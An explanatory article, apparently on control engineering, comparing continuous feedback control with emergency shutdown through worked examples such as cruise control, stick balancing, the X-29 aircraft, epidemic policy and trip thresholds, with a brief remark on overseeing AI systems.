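# Continuous Feedback Control and Emergency Shutdown for Automated Systems

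## What feedback control and emergency shutdown are

Feedback control and emergency shutdown are two ways of keeping an automated system within acceptable limits. Feedback control means repeatedly measuring what the system is doing, comparing the measurement with a target and basing a correction on the difference, as a car's cruise control does. An emergency shutdown, popularly called a kill switch, is a single intervention that ends normal operation and puts the system into a fixed fallback condition. The red button beside a factory robot triggers one. Both ideas are older than the computer, and both now appear in arguments about how to keep artificial intelligence within limits.

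### The feedback loop

Cruise control holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen, and the terms engineers use to describe it also apply to reactors, markets and power grids. The car is the *controlled system*, or "plant". Its *state* is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment (here, just the speed). The *target* is the chosen speed, and the *error* is the target minus the measured speed. The *correction* is the change in throttle, and the *gain* is the amount of correction per unit of error. If the throttle runs from 0 to 1 and the gain is 0.5, then when the car is 1 m/s too slow, the throttle increases by 0.5, or half its range.

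*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) simulates a car with that gain driving up a 4° slope at 20 m/s. If the throttle stayed fixed, gravity would at first slow the car by about 0.7 m/s every second. With feedback, the controller opens the throttle from 0.17 to almost full, the car slows by less than 1 m/s, and it is back at its target speed after 20 seconds. The controller has no map of the road, and it does not need to know the car's weight. In another simulation, cars with masses from 1,000 to 3,000 kg all reach their new speed within about 5 seconds. Much of the appeal of feedback is that it works without this information, but it can correct an error only after the error has occurred.

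Proportional correction, which adds throttle in proportion to the error, would not have brought the car all the way back to its set speed by itself. Climbing takes more throttle than driving on the flat, and if the extra throttle comes only from the error, some error has to remain. Based on the simplified car model in the second edition of Åström and Murray's *Feedback Systems* (2020), that error would be about 1 m/s here. *Integral action* removes it by adding a correction that keeps growing for as long as the error lasts.

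In James Watt's steam engine governor, spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage narrows the steam valve. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in *On Governors* (1868) that a stronger driving force still raises the speed permanently, though by less than it would without the device. He called such devices "moderators" and reserved "governor" for machines that keep adding resistance until the speed returns to normal.

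### Stable and unstable systems

Let *x* be the deviation from the target. A very simple model of how it changes is

dx/dt = ax + u

The left side is the rate at which the deviation changes. On the right, *u* is the correction and *a* is the growth rate, the rate at which a deviation grows if nobody acts. When *u* is zero and *a* is negative, the deviation shrinks toward zero and the system is stable. If *a* is positive instead, the deviation doubles every 0.69/*a* units of time and the system is unstable.

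The textbook car has an *a* of −0.01 per second, so it is stable but sluggish. On a level road with a fixed throttle, a deviation in speed would take 69 seconds to halve. A stick balanced upright on a palm is unstable. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) gives its growth rate as √(*g*/*l*), where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *l* is the stick's length. For a one-metre stick, the rate is 3.1 per second, so the lean doubles every 0.22 seconds.

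With feedback of gain *k*, the control input is *u* = −*kx* and the equation becomes dx/dt = (a − k)x. When *k* is larger than *a*, a − k is negative and the deviation shrinks. In practice, to *stabilise* a system means to bring its state back to an acceptable range after a disturbance and keep it there.

According to Åström and Murray, the Wright brothers deliberately built the Flyer to be unstable, because other aviators' stable aircraft manoeuvred too poorly to get into the air, and they relied on feedback control to fly it. The pilot acted as the feedback controller by constantly adjusting the front rudder, and the Flyer would have crashed if he had let go of the stick. Sperry's autopilot later took over this tiring job, using a gyroscope to sense the vertical and a mechanism to move the stick. It held a Curtiss aircraft level while a mechanic walked on the wing.

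### When the correction causes the trouble

Corrections take time to work in a real loop, so too much gain can make it unstable, even though the equation implies that more gain is always better. Åström and Murray simulate a process with three equal lags in a row, under proportional control, and command it to move by one unit. With a gain of 1, it ends up 0.5 short. Gains of 2 and 5 cut the shortfall to 0.33 and 0.17, but the process oscillates more before settling. At a gain of 8 it is unstable, although it is stable with no controller.

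Suppose a deviation of 10 would stay at 10 if nobody acted. At each step, the controller subtracts the gain times the deviation it measured one step earlier.

| Gain | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 |

With a gain of 1, the first correction removes the whole deviation of 10. Because of the delay, the controller then acts on its old reading of 10 and subtracts another 10, so the system oscillates indefinitely. With a gain of 1.2, the oscillations grow. Without the delay, a gain of 1 would remove the deviation in one step. How much delay a loop can tolerate depends on how fast the controlled system changes.

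Maxwell had seen this in mechanical governors. He distinguished four kinds of disturbance, which grow steadily, shrink steadily, swing with growing amplitude or swing with shrinking amplitude. A good governor allows only the two kinds that shrink. He complained that inventors usually thought about how the mechanism was meant to act and overlooked the swings. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin built a governor with adjustable regulating power. Increasing that power made the regulation faster, until the governor began to oscillate and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell's remedy was to add friction by hanging a weight from the governor in a thick liquid.

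A less dramatic drawback of feedback, which Åström lists alongside instability, is that it feeds measurement noise into the system. If a car's speedometer reading jitters, a controller that relies on it will make the car jitter too.

### What counts as a shutdown

Nuclear engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Scram* defines it as the sudden shutting down of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods, either automatically or by the operator. Operators also use control rods to adjust a reactor's power in small steps. Since the same hardware serves both purposes, whether an action is regulation or shutdown depends on whether it ends normal operation.

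*Stop Categories*, a page from the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, describes the three types of stop in the machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in an orderly way and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. Categories 0 and 1 are shutdowns, while category 2 is closer to a *pause*, since the arm holds its place and can carry on. A category 1 stop needs a working controller until the arm is still, so it can't be relied on if the controller has failed.

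The European Union makes similar distinctions in its Machinery Regulation (2023). A normal stop halts the machine and then cuts power to the moving parts. An "operational stop" leaves the power on, and the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop must latch, so that releasing the button permits a restart but does not cause one. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards and exempts machines on which it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time.

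*Throttling* reduces a system's speed, permissions or resources without stopping it. Chips for AI work throttle automatically. NVIDIA's manual for its monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, describes software that lowers a chip's clock speed when the chip draws too much power, and hardware that cuts it by half or more when the chip is too hot. The manual also covers "draining", in which a chip accepts no new users while its operator prepares to power it down.

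*Rollback* means restoring a system to an earlier saved condition, such as last week's version of a program, and continuing from there. The system often has to stop briefly first. Rollback changes only what was saved, so restoring a trading program to its morning state does not undo the trades it made that afternoon.

A single chip can use one measurement for regulation, throttling and shutdown. *Nvidia-smi GPU target temperature / Maximum Operating Temperature*, a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists the temperature settings of an A4000 graphics card as a target of 90 °C, a slowdown at 100 °C and a shutdown at 103 °C. The 103 °C figure is a *trip threshold*, the measured value that triggers a shutdown. The user complained that the card already reported heat throttling at 90 °C, so the listed thresholds may not fully describe how it behaves.

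Whether an action counts as a shutdown also depends on which system is meant. Pressing the brake pedal shuts down a car's cruise control, but the car keeps moving under the driver's control.

### Three distinctions inside "continuous versus discrete"

Calling feedback "continuous" and shutdown "discrete" is ambiguous, because the words can refer to the size of the action (graded or all-or-nothing), how often it happens (constantly or occasionally), or what triggers it (a mechanism or a person). A device can be continuous in one of these senses and discrete in another.

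A household thermostat regulates by feedback because it measures the room temperature, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Its correction is not proportional to the error, since the heater is either on or off, which Åström and Murray call on-off control. Any error, however small, brings the full correction, so the temperature swings around the target, which is acceptable if the swings are small. Designers usually add *hysteresis*, which means using one threshold to intervene and a different one to return to normal. A heater might come on at 19 °C and go off at 21 °C to avoid switching on and off repeatedly around 20 °C. A good thermostat also switches the heater off slightly early to allow for heat that has yet to reach the room.

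A lorry's speed limiter is the reverse case. It can reduce the fuel in small amounts, but it does nothing until the lorry reaches the set speed. NVIDIA's power cap works similarly.

Removing a device on an ordinary day would show whether it acts constantly or only occasionally. A house in January would soon get too cold or too hot without its thermostat, but a lorry that never exceeds 70 km/h would drive the same without its speed limiter.

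| Device | Size of action | How often it acts | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Graded | Constantly | Mechanism |
| Pilot of the Wright Flyer | Graded | Constantly | Person |
| Thermostat | All-or-nothing | Constantly | Mechanism |
| Speed limiter | Graded | Occasionally | Mechanism |
| Reactor scram | All-or-nothing | Occasionally | Either |
| Emergency stop button | All-or-nothing | Occasionally | Person |

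Someone who says "continuous control is safer than a kill switch" could mean that it makes fine adjustments, that it monitors constantly, or that it doesn't wait for a slow human, and the evidence for each is different. Automatic shutdown is also routine. For example, under the EU regulation, remote-controlled machines must stop by themselves if the driver loses control, a safety-related part develops a fault, or an expected validation signal fails to arrive in time.

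### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that laws and standards for AI blur the difference between watching a system and controlling it. They define *control* as acting on the system, before or during operation, to prevent a failure. *Oversight*, in their terms, either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of policy and management; it detects failures, repairs the damage or creates incentives to do better next time. An alarm that alerts a human to odd behaviour is oversight, and it prevents harm only if the human then has a control to use.

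The distinction between control and oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector provides oversight if the automated line is treated as a separate system, but is part of the control if both are treated as one system. Manheim and Homewood treat this choice as a management decision, which seems right, though it means a company can relabel its oversight as control without changing anything on the factory floor.

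The EU's rules for autonomous mobile machinery combine feedback control and emergency shutdown. A remote supervisor receives information and alerts but need not watch all the time, and may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while carrying out the supervisor's orders.

That division of labour makes sense because of *delay*, the whole interval from a deviation arising to the correction taking effect, including the time a person needs to notice and decide. A supervisor who takes ten seconds to respond to an alarm can manage the temperature of a warm room, but can't balance a stick whose lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. A stop button doesn't help with the stick either, because it falls over when nobody is balancing it. It is better to stop a robot arm with a jammed joint, even though some production is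 lost. Choosing an intervention therefore depends on whether it stabilises the system, how quickly it has to act, and what is lost by using it.

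## How fast a system feedback control can keep stable

Whether feedback can stabilize an unstable system depends mainly on the growth rate of deviations multiplied by the feedback delay. If this product is large, a deviation grows a lot before the correction for it arrives. A controller that corrects in proportion to the measured deviation works only if the product is below 1. Controllers that predict the system's behavior can handle a larger product, but they need an accurate model of the system, and any error in the measurement or the model grows along with the deviation.

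### The delay limit

The equation dx/dt = (a − k)x assumes that corrections act at once. With a delay of τ it becomes

dx/dt = ax(t) − kx(t − τ)

where x(t − τ) is the deviation as it stood τ earlier. If the deviation changes slowly compared with the delay, that old value is roughly the current value minus the change since then, or x − τ dx/dt. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

(1 − kτ) dx/dt = (a − k)x

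The deviation shrinks if the gain k is between a and 1/τ, which is possible only if aτ is below 1. A lower gain is too weak to overcome the growth, and a higher one overcorrects.

This shortcut understates how much gain a loop with a short delay can take, but the limit on aτ is exact. At the border between stable and unstable, the deviation swings for ever at a constant size. Inserting such a swing, with frequency ω, into the original equation gives a = k cos ωτ and ω = k sin ωτ. Solving for the delay gives the longest one that a particular gain can handle:

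τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that this longest delay is just under 1/a when the gain barely exceeds a, and falls steadily toward zero as the gain rises. No gain can stabilize the system if the delay is 1/a or longer.

A deviation that doubles every 10 minutes has a growth rate of 0.069 per minute, so the delay has to be less than 14.4 minutes. The formula also shows that the range of workable gains narrows as the delay approaches this limit.

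| Total delay | Gains that stabilise the system |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 to 10.7 times a |
| 5 minutes | 1 to 3.9 times a |
| 10 minutes | 1 to 1.7 times a |
| 13 minutes | 1 to 1.17 times a |
| 14.4 minutes or more | None |

With a 13-minute delay, a controller is unstable if its corrections turn out 20% stronger or weaker than its designer expected, whatever strength the designer chose within the stable range. That is too close to the limit for a real system.

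The more protection a designer wants, the further below this limit a real system has to stay. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, requires that the loop at most double the effect of a disturbance. By a rule from Åström, aτ must then be below 0.156, so the delay must be less than about a quarter of the doubling time, or two and a quarter minutes in the 10-minute example.

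Casella's own example was a government that tightens or loosens restrictions according to the daily count of new infections. Just before the lockdowns of early 2020, with partial restrictions or public caution already slowing the spread, infections in China, Italy, France and the UK doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days. The delay was 9 to 12 days, because people took a test only after falling ill and laboratories took time to report. These figures put aτ between about 1.1 and 1.9, well above the 0.156 that Casella wanted. Casella concluded that fine adjustment would work only if each infected person infected fewer than 1.1 others on average. The calculation optimistically assumes that the authorities know exactly how much each restriction achieves. But it covers only linear controllers, and Casella says that no theorem extends it to every possible policy.

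The alternative was a single measure strong enough to make the growth rate negative. Such a measure needs no fine tuning, but it is still subject to the delay. In Casella's model, active reported cases peaked at 8 times their level on the day of the lockdown in Italy and 10 times in France.

### What prediction can add

The limit of 1/a applies to proportional correction. A controller can also use past measurements, for instance to estimate how fast the deviation is changing. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) cites a result that, for a system with one growing mode, the best linear controller with fixed settings can handle delays up to 2/a, or 29 minutes in the 10-minute example. The result assumes that the designer does not know the delay in advance, so one controller has to work for every delay from zero up to the limit.

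If the delay is known and constant, a controller can do better still by acting on a forecast. It calculates what the deviation will be when the correction arrives:

predicted deviation = e^(aτ) × current deviation + effect of the corrections already on their way

The first term is the growth during the delay. The second is needed because a controller that doesn't account for its recent corrections will repeat them, which caused the swings in the delayed loop with a gain of 1. With a perfect forecast, the deviation follows dx/dt = (a − k)x once the first correction has arrived, as if there were no delay, and in theory aτ has no upper limit.

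The factor e^(aτ) makes the forecast sensitive to errors. If the deviation doubles every 10 minutes and the delay is an hour, the factor is 64, so a measurement error of 1 unit becomes a forecast error of 64 units. An error in the growth rate also grows with the delay. If the true rate is 10% higher than the model's, the deviation grows 97-fold in the hour instead of 64-fold, and the forecast is too low by a third. With a delay of 5 minutes, the factor is only 1.4, and the same error in the growth rate has little effect on the forecast.

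A better algorithm can't remove this factor. In *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, Leong and Doyle (2016) prove that for an unstable system with a delay, the worst-case amplification of measurement noise is at least e^(aτ) with any linear controller. Prediction therefore replaces a hard limit with worst-case noise amplification that grows at least exponentially with the delay.

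The Smith predictor, the best-known predictive design, runs one model of the system with the delay and another without it, and uses the difference between their outputs to correct the measurement. It cannot stabilise an unstable system, because the controller cancels the growing mode only in the equations, and the mode keeps growing in the machine (*Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, 2022). Even when the system is stable, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) shows that a mismatch between the model and the real system, in either the dynamics or the delay, creates a leftover feedback loop that can itself become unstable. Wafi's stability theorem for the design explicitly excludes unstable systems.

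Forecasting predictors can stabilise unstable systems, but they have a similar weakness. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows that when the model is imperfect, the delay that the forecast was supposed to remove reappears in the loop. How much prediction helps therefore depends on how well someone has measured the system beforehand. Engineers can do this for a machine that behaves the same way every day, but it is harder for a new virus.

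### Balancing a stick

Stick balancing is a convenient test of human limits because one can change the growth rate by changing the stick's length. Short sticks fall faster and are harder to balance. Weight makes little difference. Leong and Doyle calculate that a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to stabilise than a light stick of the same length, though it is more tiring to hold.

Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay, most of it visual processing. If the stick's mass sits one metre above the hand, the growth rate is 3.1 per second and the worst-case noise amplification is at least 2.6. At 25 cm, the amplification is at least 6.5. Looking at a point halfway between the hand and the mass multiplies the minimum amplification by almost six, however skilled the person is, because the stick can swing while that point appears to stay still.

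A person who reacts to both the angle of the stick and its speed of rotation can stabilise it only if it is longer than

(3/4)gτ²

where *g* is gravitational acceleration. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) use this formula in *Virtual stick balancing*, and for a delay of about 0.3 seconds it gives 0.7 metres. It is equivalent to an aτ of 1.41, which is between the limit of 1 for simple proportional correction and the limit of 2 for the best fixed linear controller. (Kovacs and colleagues spread the mass evenly along the stick, so a stick of a given length falls faster than in the calculation with the mass at the top.)

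Kovacs and colleagues tested the relationship on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. The equipment added 0.12 seconds to each person's own delay, and the researchers then increased the delay in steps of 0.05 seconds. The shortest stick that people could balance grew with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts, but was longer than the formula's minimum. They attribute the difference to errors in sensing and movement. In their model, a 10% error in how strongly the person responds to the angle raises the minimum length from 0.71 to 1.67 metres, and a 50% error raises it to 6.4 metres. The participants were novices on their first day, so practised balancers would probably do better.

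Machines have shorter delays but face the same limit. The University of Waterloo's *Inverted Pendulum with Delayed Feedback* describes an experiment in which an automatically controlled base keeps a pendulum upright only while the delay is below about 0.062 seconds.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

A loop can be stable and still handle some disturbances badly. Engineers measure this with the *sensitivity*, S, which is the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Sensitivity depends on the frequency of the disturbance, so an aircraft's controller may remove the effect of a slow change in wind but amplify the effect of rapid turbulence.

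The engineer Hendrik Bode found that the logarithm of the sensitivity, added up over all frequencies, is a fixed amount. Later work extended the result to unstable systems:

∫ ln S(ω) dω = πp

Here ω is frequency, running from zero to infinity, and *p* is the growth rate, which engineers call the unstable pole. If several modes grow, their rates add. Where feedback helps, S is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. For a stable system the total is zero, so improvement at some frequencies is offset by equal deterioration at others. For an unstable system the deterioration must exceed the improvement by an amount proportional to the growth rate.

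In *Respect the Unstable*, a prize lecture to control engineers, Gunter Stein (1989) centred an argument about dangerous machines on this integral. In the published version, Stein (2003) calls it a conservation law and proposes the name "dirt" for the conserved quantity. Stein compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt from one frequency to another but can't get rid of it. A designer using modern software is digging by remote control, and may not notice where the dirt has gone until the machine is switched on.

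Feedback that reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies amplifies it at others. Spreading this amplification over an infinite range of frequencies, so that it is too small at any one of them to do harm, would take far more bandwidth than is practical, as Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) explain in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*. Stein points out that even a small amplification spread this way requires the loop to respond in a precisely controlled way, and real hardware stops doing so above some frequency because structures bend, motors lag and computers sample at a limited rate. That frequency is the *available bandwidth*, Ωa, and nearly all the amplification has to fit below it.

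Stein uses this integral to explain why short sticks are hard to balance. A person's feedback loop works as intended up to about 2 cycles per second, which engineers write as 10 to 15 radians per second (rad/s). If the sensitivity is the same at every frequency up to Ωa, the integral gives it a minimum of e^(πp/Ωa), which rises steeply for sticks shorter than about 45 cm. That length is well below the 70 cm from the delay formula, partly because Stein uses a rough figure for human bandwidth. Both calculations imply that people can't balance a pencil.

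### The X-29 and X-59 aircraft

The X-29 was an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, the extra lift pushed it up further. Designers accept this instability because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downward, which wastes lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers wanted mild instability at supersonic speeds, where the aircraft was meant to benefit from it. But lift moves forward when an aircraft drops below the speed of sound, and at those speeds the instability's growth rate reached 6 per second. By Stein's formula, flying the X-29 by hand would be like balancing a stick about a foot long.

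How well could any controller do? Stein assumed a sensitivity with a simple shape. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, the limit of the range in which the aircraft should perform well. It then stays at its peak value M up to the available bandwidth Ωa, and is 1 above that. The contributions to Bode's integral are:

- from 0 to Ω1: Ω1(ln M − 1)
- from Ω1 to Ωa: (Ωa − Ω1) ln M
- above Ωa: 0, since the logarithm of 1 is 0

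They add up to Ωa ln M − Ω1, which has to equal πp. Solving for the peak gives

M = exp[(πp + Ω1)/Ωa]

For the X-29, p was 6 per second, Ω1 was 3 rad/s and Stein put Ωa at 40 rad/s. The exponent is (18.8 + 3)/40 = 0.55, so the peak is about 1.7. Feedback would make disturbances between 3 and 40 rad/s about 70% worse. A stable aircraft with the same hardware would have a peak of 1.08.

This peak limits the *phase margin*, the extra lag that the loop can take before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. US military specifications required 45 degrees. Stein's idealised controller achieved at most 35, and none of the teams working on the real aircraft found an acceptable design. The teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, though a calculation of a few lines would have shown that the requirement could not be met. The X-29 flew with an exemption from the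 specification and completed 374 test flights without incident, although the smaller margin left less room for error.

Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. At a ratio of ten, with Ω1 small enough to ignore, the formula gives a peak of 1.37, which guarantees a phase margin of at least 43 degrees, close to the military requirement. The X-29's available bandwidth was 6.7 times its unstable pole.

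In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, NASA engineer Jared Grauer later checked these figures against detailed models of the aircraft. Stein's value of 40 rad/s was about right, but the limit came from the actuators that move the control surfaces, which began to lag at about 20 rad/s. Stein had blamed the bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the flight computers, but according to NASA's records, the fuselage did not start to bend until about 70 rad/s and the computers were fast enough. In one of the models, the usable bandwidth was 16 rad/s once Grauer included the lag from sensors and filters. It rose to about 40 only because the controller used *lead compensation*, which responds to how fast a measurement is changing and so acts earlier.

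The correction matters when applying the formula to another system, because available bandwidth depends partly on the controller. Stein treated it as a property of the hardware, fixed before design begins. An engineer who had used the actuator's 20 rad/s would have calculated a peak of about 3 and might have given up on the aircraft.

Grauer then tried the method on the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin designed to produce a quieter sonic boom. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, with a pole of 3.1 per second at worst, but its longer body starts to bend at about 33 rad/s. With a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, the formula generally predicted lower peaks than models of 203 flight conditions showed. Yet when Grauer checked the gain and phase margins directly, they were adequate. Grauer concludes that Stein's analysis is useful for insight but too imprecise to set design limits.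 It seems best suited to warning designers early that a specification may be impossible, which is how Stein wished the X-29 teams had used it.

### When the controller runs out of force

So far the correction could be as large as the equation called for. Real controllers *saturate*, meaning that they reach a point where they are already pushing as hard or as fast as they can. If the largest possible correction is U, an unstable system obeys

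dx/dt = ax + u, with u between −U and U

Once the deviation exceeds U/a, it grows faster than the strongest correction can reduce it, so the controller can't stop it from growing. Feedback can therefore stabilize an unstable system only in a region around its target. Stein calls this *local stability*. A system that is stable by itself has no such limit, because it drifts back even when the controller is already applying its strongest correction.

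Delay makes the region smaller. Suppose again that the deviation doubles every 10 minutes, and that the controller can remove at most 5 units per minute. The point of no return is at 72 units. If corrections take 10 minutes to arrive, the deviation doubles in the meantime, so the controller has to respond at full strength before the deviation reaches 36 units. With a 30-minute delay, it has to respond before the deviation reaches 9 units.

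A person balancing a pole on a fingertip can recover only from small tilts. *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, a study of falls, put the largest recoverable tilt at about 10 degrees for one person and 20 for another. Either could also lose the pole at a smaller tilt if their arm could not reach far enough to correct it.

Noise can push a system out of the region even without a large disturbance. In *Performance limitations for unstable SISO plants*, Havre and Skogestad analyse a system with a growth rate of 10 per second and corrections limited to between −1 and 1. Any linear controller that stabilises it must respond to the worst-case measurement noise with corrections at least 20 times as large, so noise of 0.05 uses up the whole range. When they simulated the best controller with noise 1% above that level, the corrections hit their limit and the system diverged.

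The Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, showed how this can happen in flight. It was unstable, though its deviations grew only about half as fast as the X-29's. On 2 February 1989, a prototype crashed while landing on one of its first test flights, and the pilot escaped with minor injuries. The control hardware had not failed. Investigators attributed the crash to growing oscillations in which the control surfaces were already moving as fast as their actuators allowed. A surface at that limit lags behind its commands, which adds delay when the deviation is largest. Saab redesigned the control software, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993, and Saab then redesigned the software again, this time successfully.

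Stein simulated the same behaviour with the X-29 controller. Small commands from the pilot produced normal responses, somewhat larger ones produced swings at the edge of stability, and slightly larger ones still made the aircraft diverge. Tests with small commands would not have revealed the problem. Designers of such aircraft therefore limit the size of the pilot's commands, and they have to check that the worst gust won't push the aircraft out of the stable region. Stein found the same pattern in the Chernobyl reactor, where the control rods were going in at full speed as the power rose out of control.

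### Data rate and reliability

A controller also needs enough information. If it receives its measurements over a digital link, uncertainty about the deviation grows between messages at the same rate as the deviation, and each bit received can halve it. The link therefore has to carry more than one bit per doubling time, or a/0.69 bits per unit of time. This is the *data-rate theorem*, and it holds for every coding scheme and controller. For the X-29 at its most unstable, the minimum is about 9 bits per second, which is very little for a flight computer that updated its pitch commands 40 times a second. In most systems, delay and noise cause trouble long before the data rate does. The theorem matters more when many machines share a weak radio link, or when the "link" is a person reading occasional summaries.

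The loop also has to keep running, because when feedback is all that keeps a system stable, a failed controller is as dangerous as a bad one. For pilots, in Stein's words, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die." By Stein's figures, even very good electronic equipment fails once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation, so engineers install several copies, or channels, and use the output that most of them agree on. Three channels can survive one failure, and five can survive two. Copies do not protect against a design error they all share, so the X-29 had three digital channels and three analogue ones with simpler control rules.

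### A faster controller or a slower system

Because the limit applies to the product of growth rate and delay, there are two ways to get below it. One is to shorten the delay. For an epidemic, this means faster tests and faster decisions. Casella estimates that halving the total delay would raise the manageable number of new infections per case from 1.1 to 1.2. The X-29 used lead compensation. Shortening the delay often means taking people out of the loop, since training can't reduce a person's visual delay from 0.3 seconds to 0.03.

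The other way is to reduce the growth rate. A longer stick does this, and throttling can too. Suppose a supervisor needs 20 minutes to notice a problem and correct it, while deviations double every 10 minutes. Then aτ is 1.4 and proportional correction can't work. If the supervisor runs the system at a third of its speed and every process in it slows down equally, the doubling time becomes 30 minutes and aτ falls to 0.46. That is below the theoretical limit but well above Casella's safer figure of 0.156, which would require running the system at about a ninth of its normal speed. Throttling may therefore greatly reduce the system's output.

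An intervention works only if it lowers the growth rate. Halving the deviation leaves the growth rate unchanged and gains only one doubling time, which is 10 minutes in this example. The UK's advice in March 2020 to avoid pubs and theatres slowed the growth of the COVID-19 epidemic. Casella estimates that the doubling time rose from 3.4 to 5.8 days. With a feedback delay of about 10 days, the epidemic was still growing far too fast for fine adjustment.

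Slowing a machine down can make it less stable. The X-29 became much more unstable when it slowed from supersonic speed to just below the speed of sound, so a pilot who slowed down a little in an emergency could have made the aircraft harder to stabilize. The instability eased only at lower speeds. In the models Grauer used, which are for different altitudes, the instability's growth rate is about 5.1 per second at nine-tenths of the speed of sound, 2.9 at seven-tenths and 1.5 at a quarter.

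Throttling a system in response to trouble also takes time to have an effect. The British advice took about 10 days to show up in the case numbers. A speed limit that is already in force when a deviation arises avoids this delay, but it also slows the system on all the days when nothing goes wrong.

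## When stopping a system makes it safe

Unlike a permanent speed limit, a shutdown costs little until someone uses it, and it can work with delays that would defeat feedback. However, it prevents harm only under these conditions:

- The system has a *safe state*, a condition in which people can leave it without active control and without harm.
- The shutdown can bring the system there from wherever it is now, and does no serious harm on the way.
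- The shutdown takes effect before the *point of no return*, beyond which even the strongest available intervention comes too late.

When a car's accelerator jams, the safe state is parked at the roadside with the engine off. Switching off the engine gets the car there from an empty road, but not from a level crossing, where the car may stop on the tracks. If the car is already ten metres from a wall, it is too late for either the switch or the brakes to prevent a crash.

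### Where to set the trip threshold

A deviation keeps growing after it crosses the trip threshold, because the stop takes time to work. Let T be the threshold and L the limit, meaning the largest deviation from which the shutdown can still prevent harm. If the deviation grows at rate a and the total delay is τ, it will have reached Te^(aτ) by the time the stop takes effect. That must not exceed L, so the highest safe threshold is

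T = L e^(−aτ)

If the deviation doubles every 10 minutes and the response takes 5 minutes, aτ is 0.35 and the system has to trip at 71% of the limit. With a 10-minute response it has to trip at 50%.

A longer delay requires a lower threshold, and eventually the threshold is so low that the sensors can't tell a real deviation from ordinary variation. If d is the smallest deviation they can detect, T cannot be below d, and therefore

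aτ ≤ ln(L/d)

When the limit is 1,000 times the smallest detectable deviation, aτ can be as high as 6.9. Simple proportional feedback fails at 1. For a deviation that doubles every 10 minutes, the comparison looks like this:

| Total delay | aτ | Trip threshold | Can proportional feedback stabilise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.35 | 71% of the limit | Yes |
| 10 minutes | 0.69 | 50% | Yes, with little margin |
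| 20 minutes | 1.4 | 25% | No |
| 60 minutes | 4.2 | 1.6% | No |
| 100 minutes | 6.9 | 0.1% | No |

Shutdown doesn't require anyone to work out how large the correction should be. It happens once, at full strength, so it can't oscillate as a delayed feedback loop can. The measurement only has to provide a warning early enough.

In this example, halving the growth rate doubles the permissible delay, while a sensor ten times as sensitive adds only 33 minutes to it. If nobody can detect the deviation until it reaches 37% of the limit, shutdown loses its advantage over proportional feedback, because both require aτ to stay below 1.

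Engineers in the chemical and oil industries make a similar calculation using time. The *process safety time* is the interval between a fault and the accident it would cause if no safety system intervened. For a deviation that grows exponentially from d to L at rate a, it is ln(L/d)/a, or about 100 minutes in the 1,000-to-1 case. Detection, decision and the stop must all fit within that time. The deviation takes about 95 minutes to reach a threshold at 71% of the limit, which leaves only about 5 minutes for the response.

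### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the growth rate is known and constant. Suppose the true rate is 10% higher than the designer thought. With a 5-minute delay, the deviation overshoots the limit by 3.5%, which a modest safety margin would cover. With a 100-minute delay, it reaches twice the limit. The same exponential factor magnifies errors in predictive control. A cautious designer therefore uses the highest plausible growth rate in the formula, which gives a lower threshold. The drawback is that a lower threshold causes more false alarms.

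The deviation also has to start small. If a pipe bursts and the pressure jumps past the limit at once, no threshold will help.

The formula also assumes that the stop is complete once the delay is over. Real machines coast after shutdown, and hot equipment takes time to cool. The designer has to include this extra time in the delay or set L low enough to allow for it.

Finally, it assumes that stopping moves the system toward a safe state, which was probably false at Chernobyl.

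### An escalator that nobody stopped

An escalator's safe state is easy to reach because a stopped escalator can still be used as stairs. Escalators in Boston's subway have a red stop button at each end. According to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority, the MBTA, says anyone may press one in an emergency.

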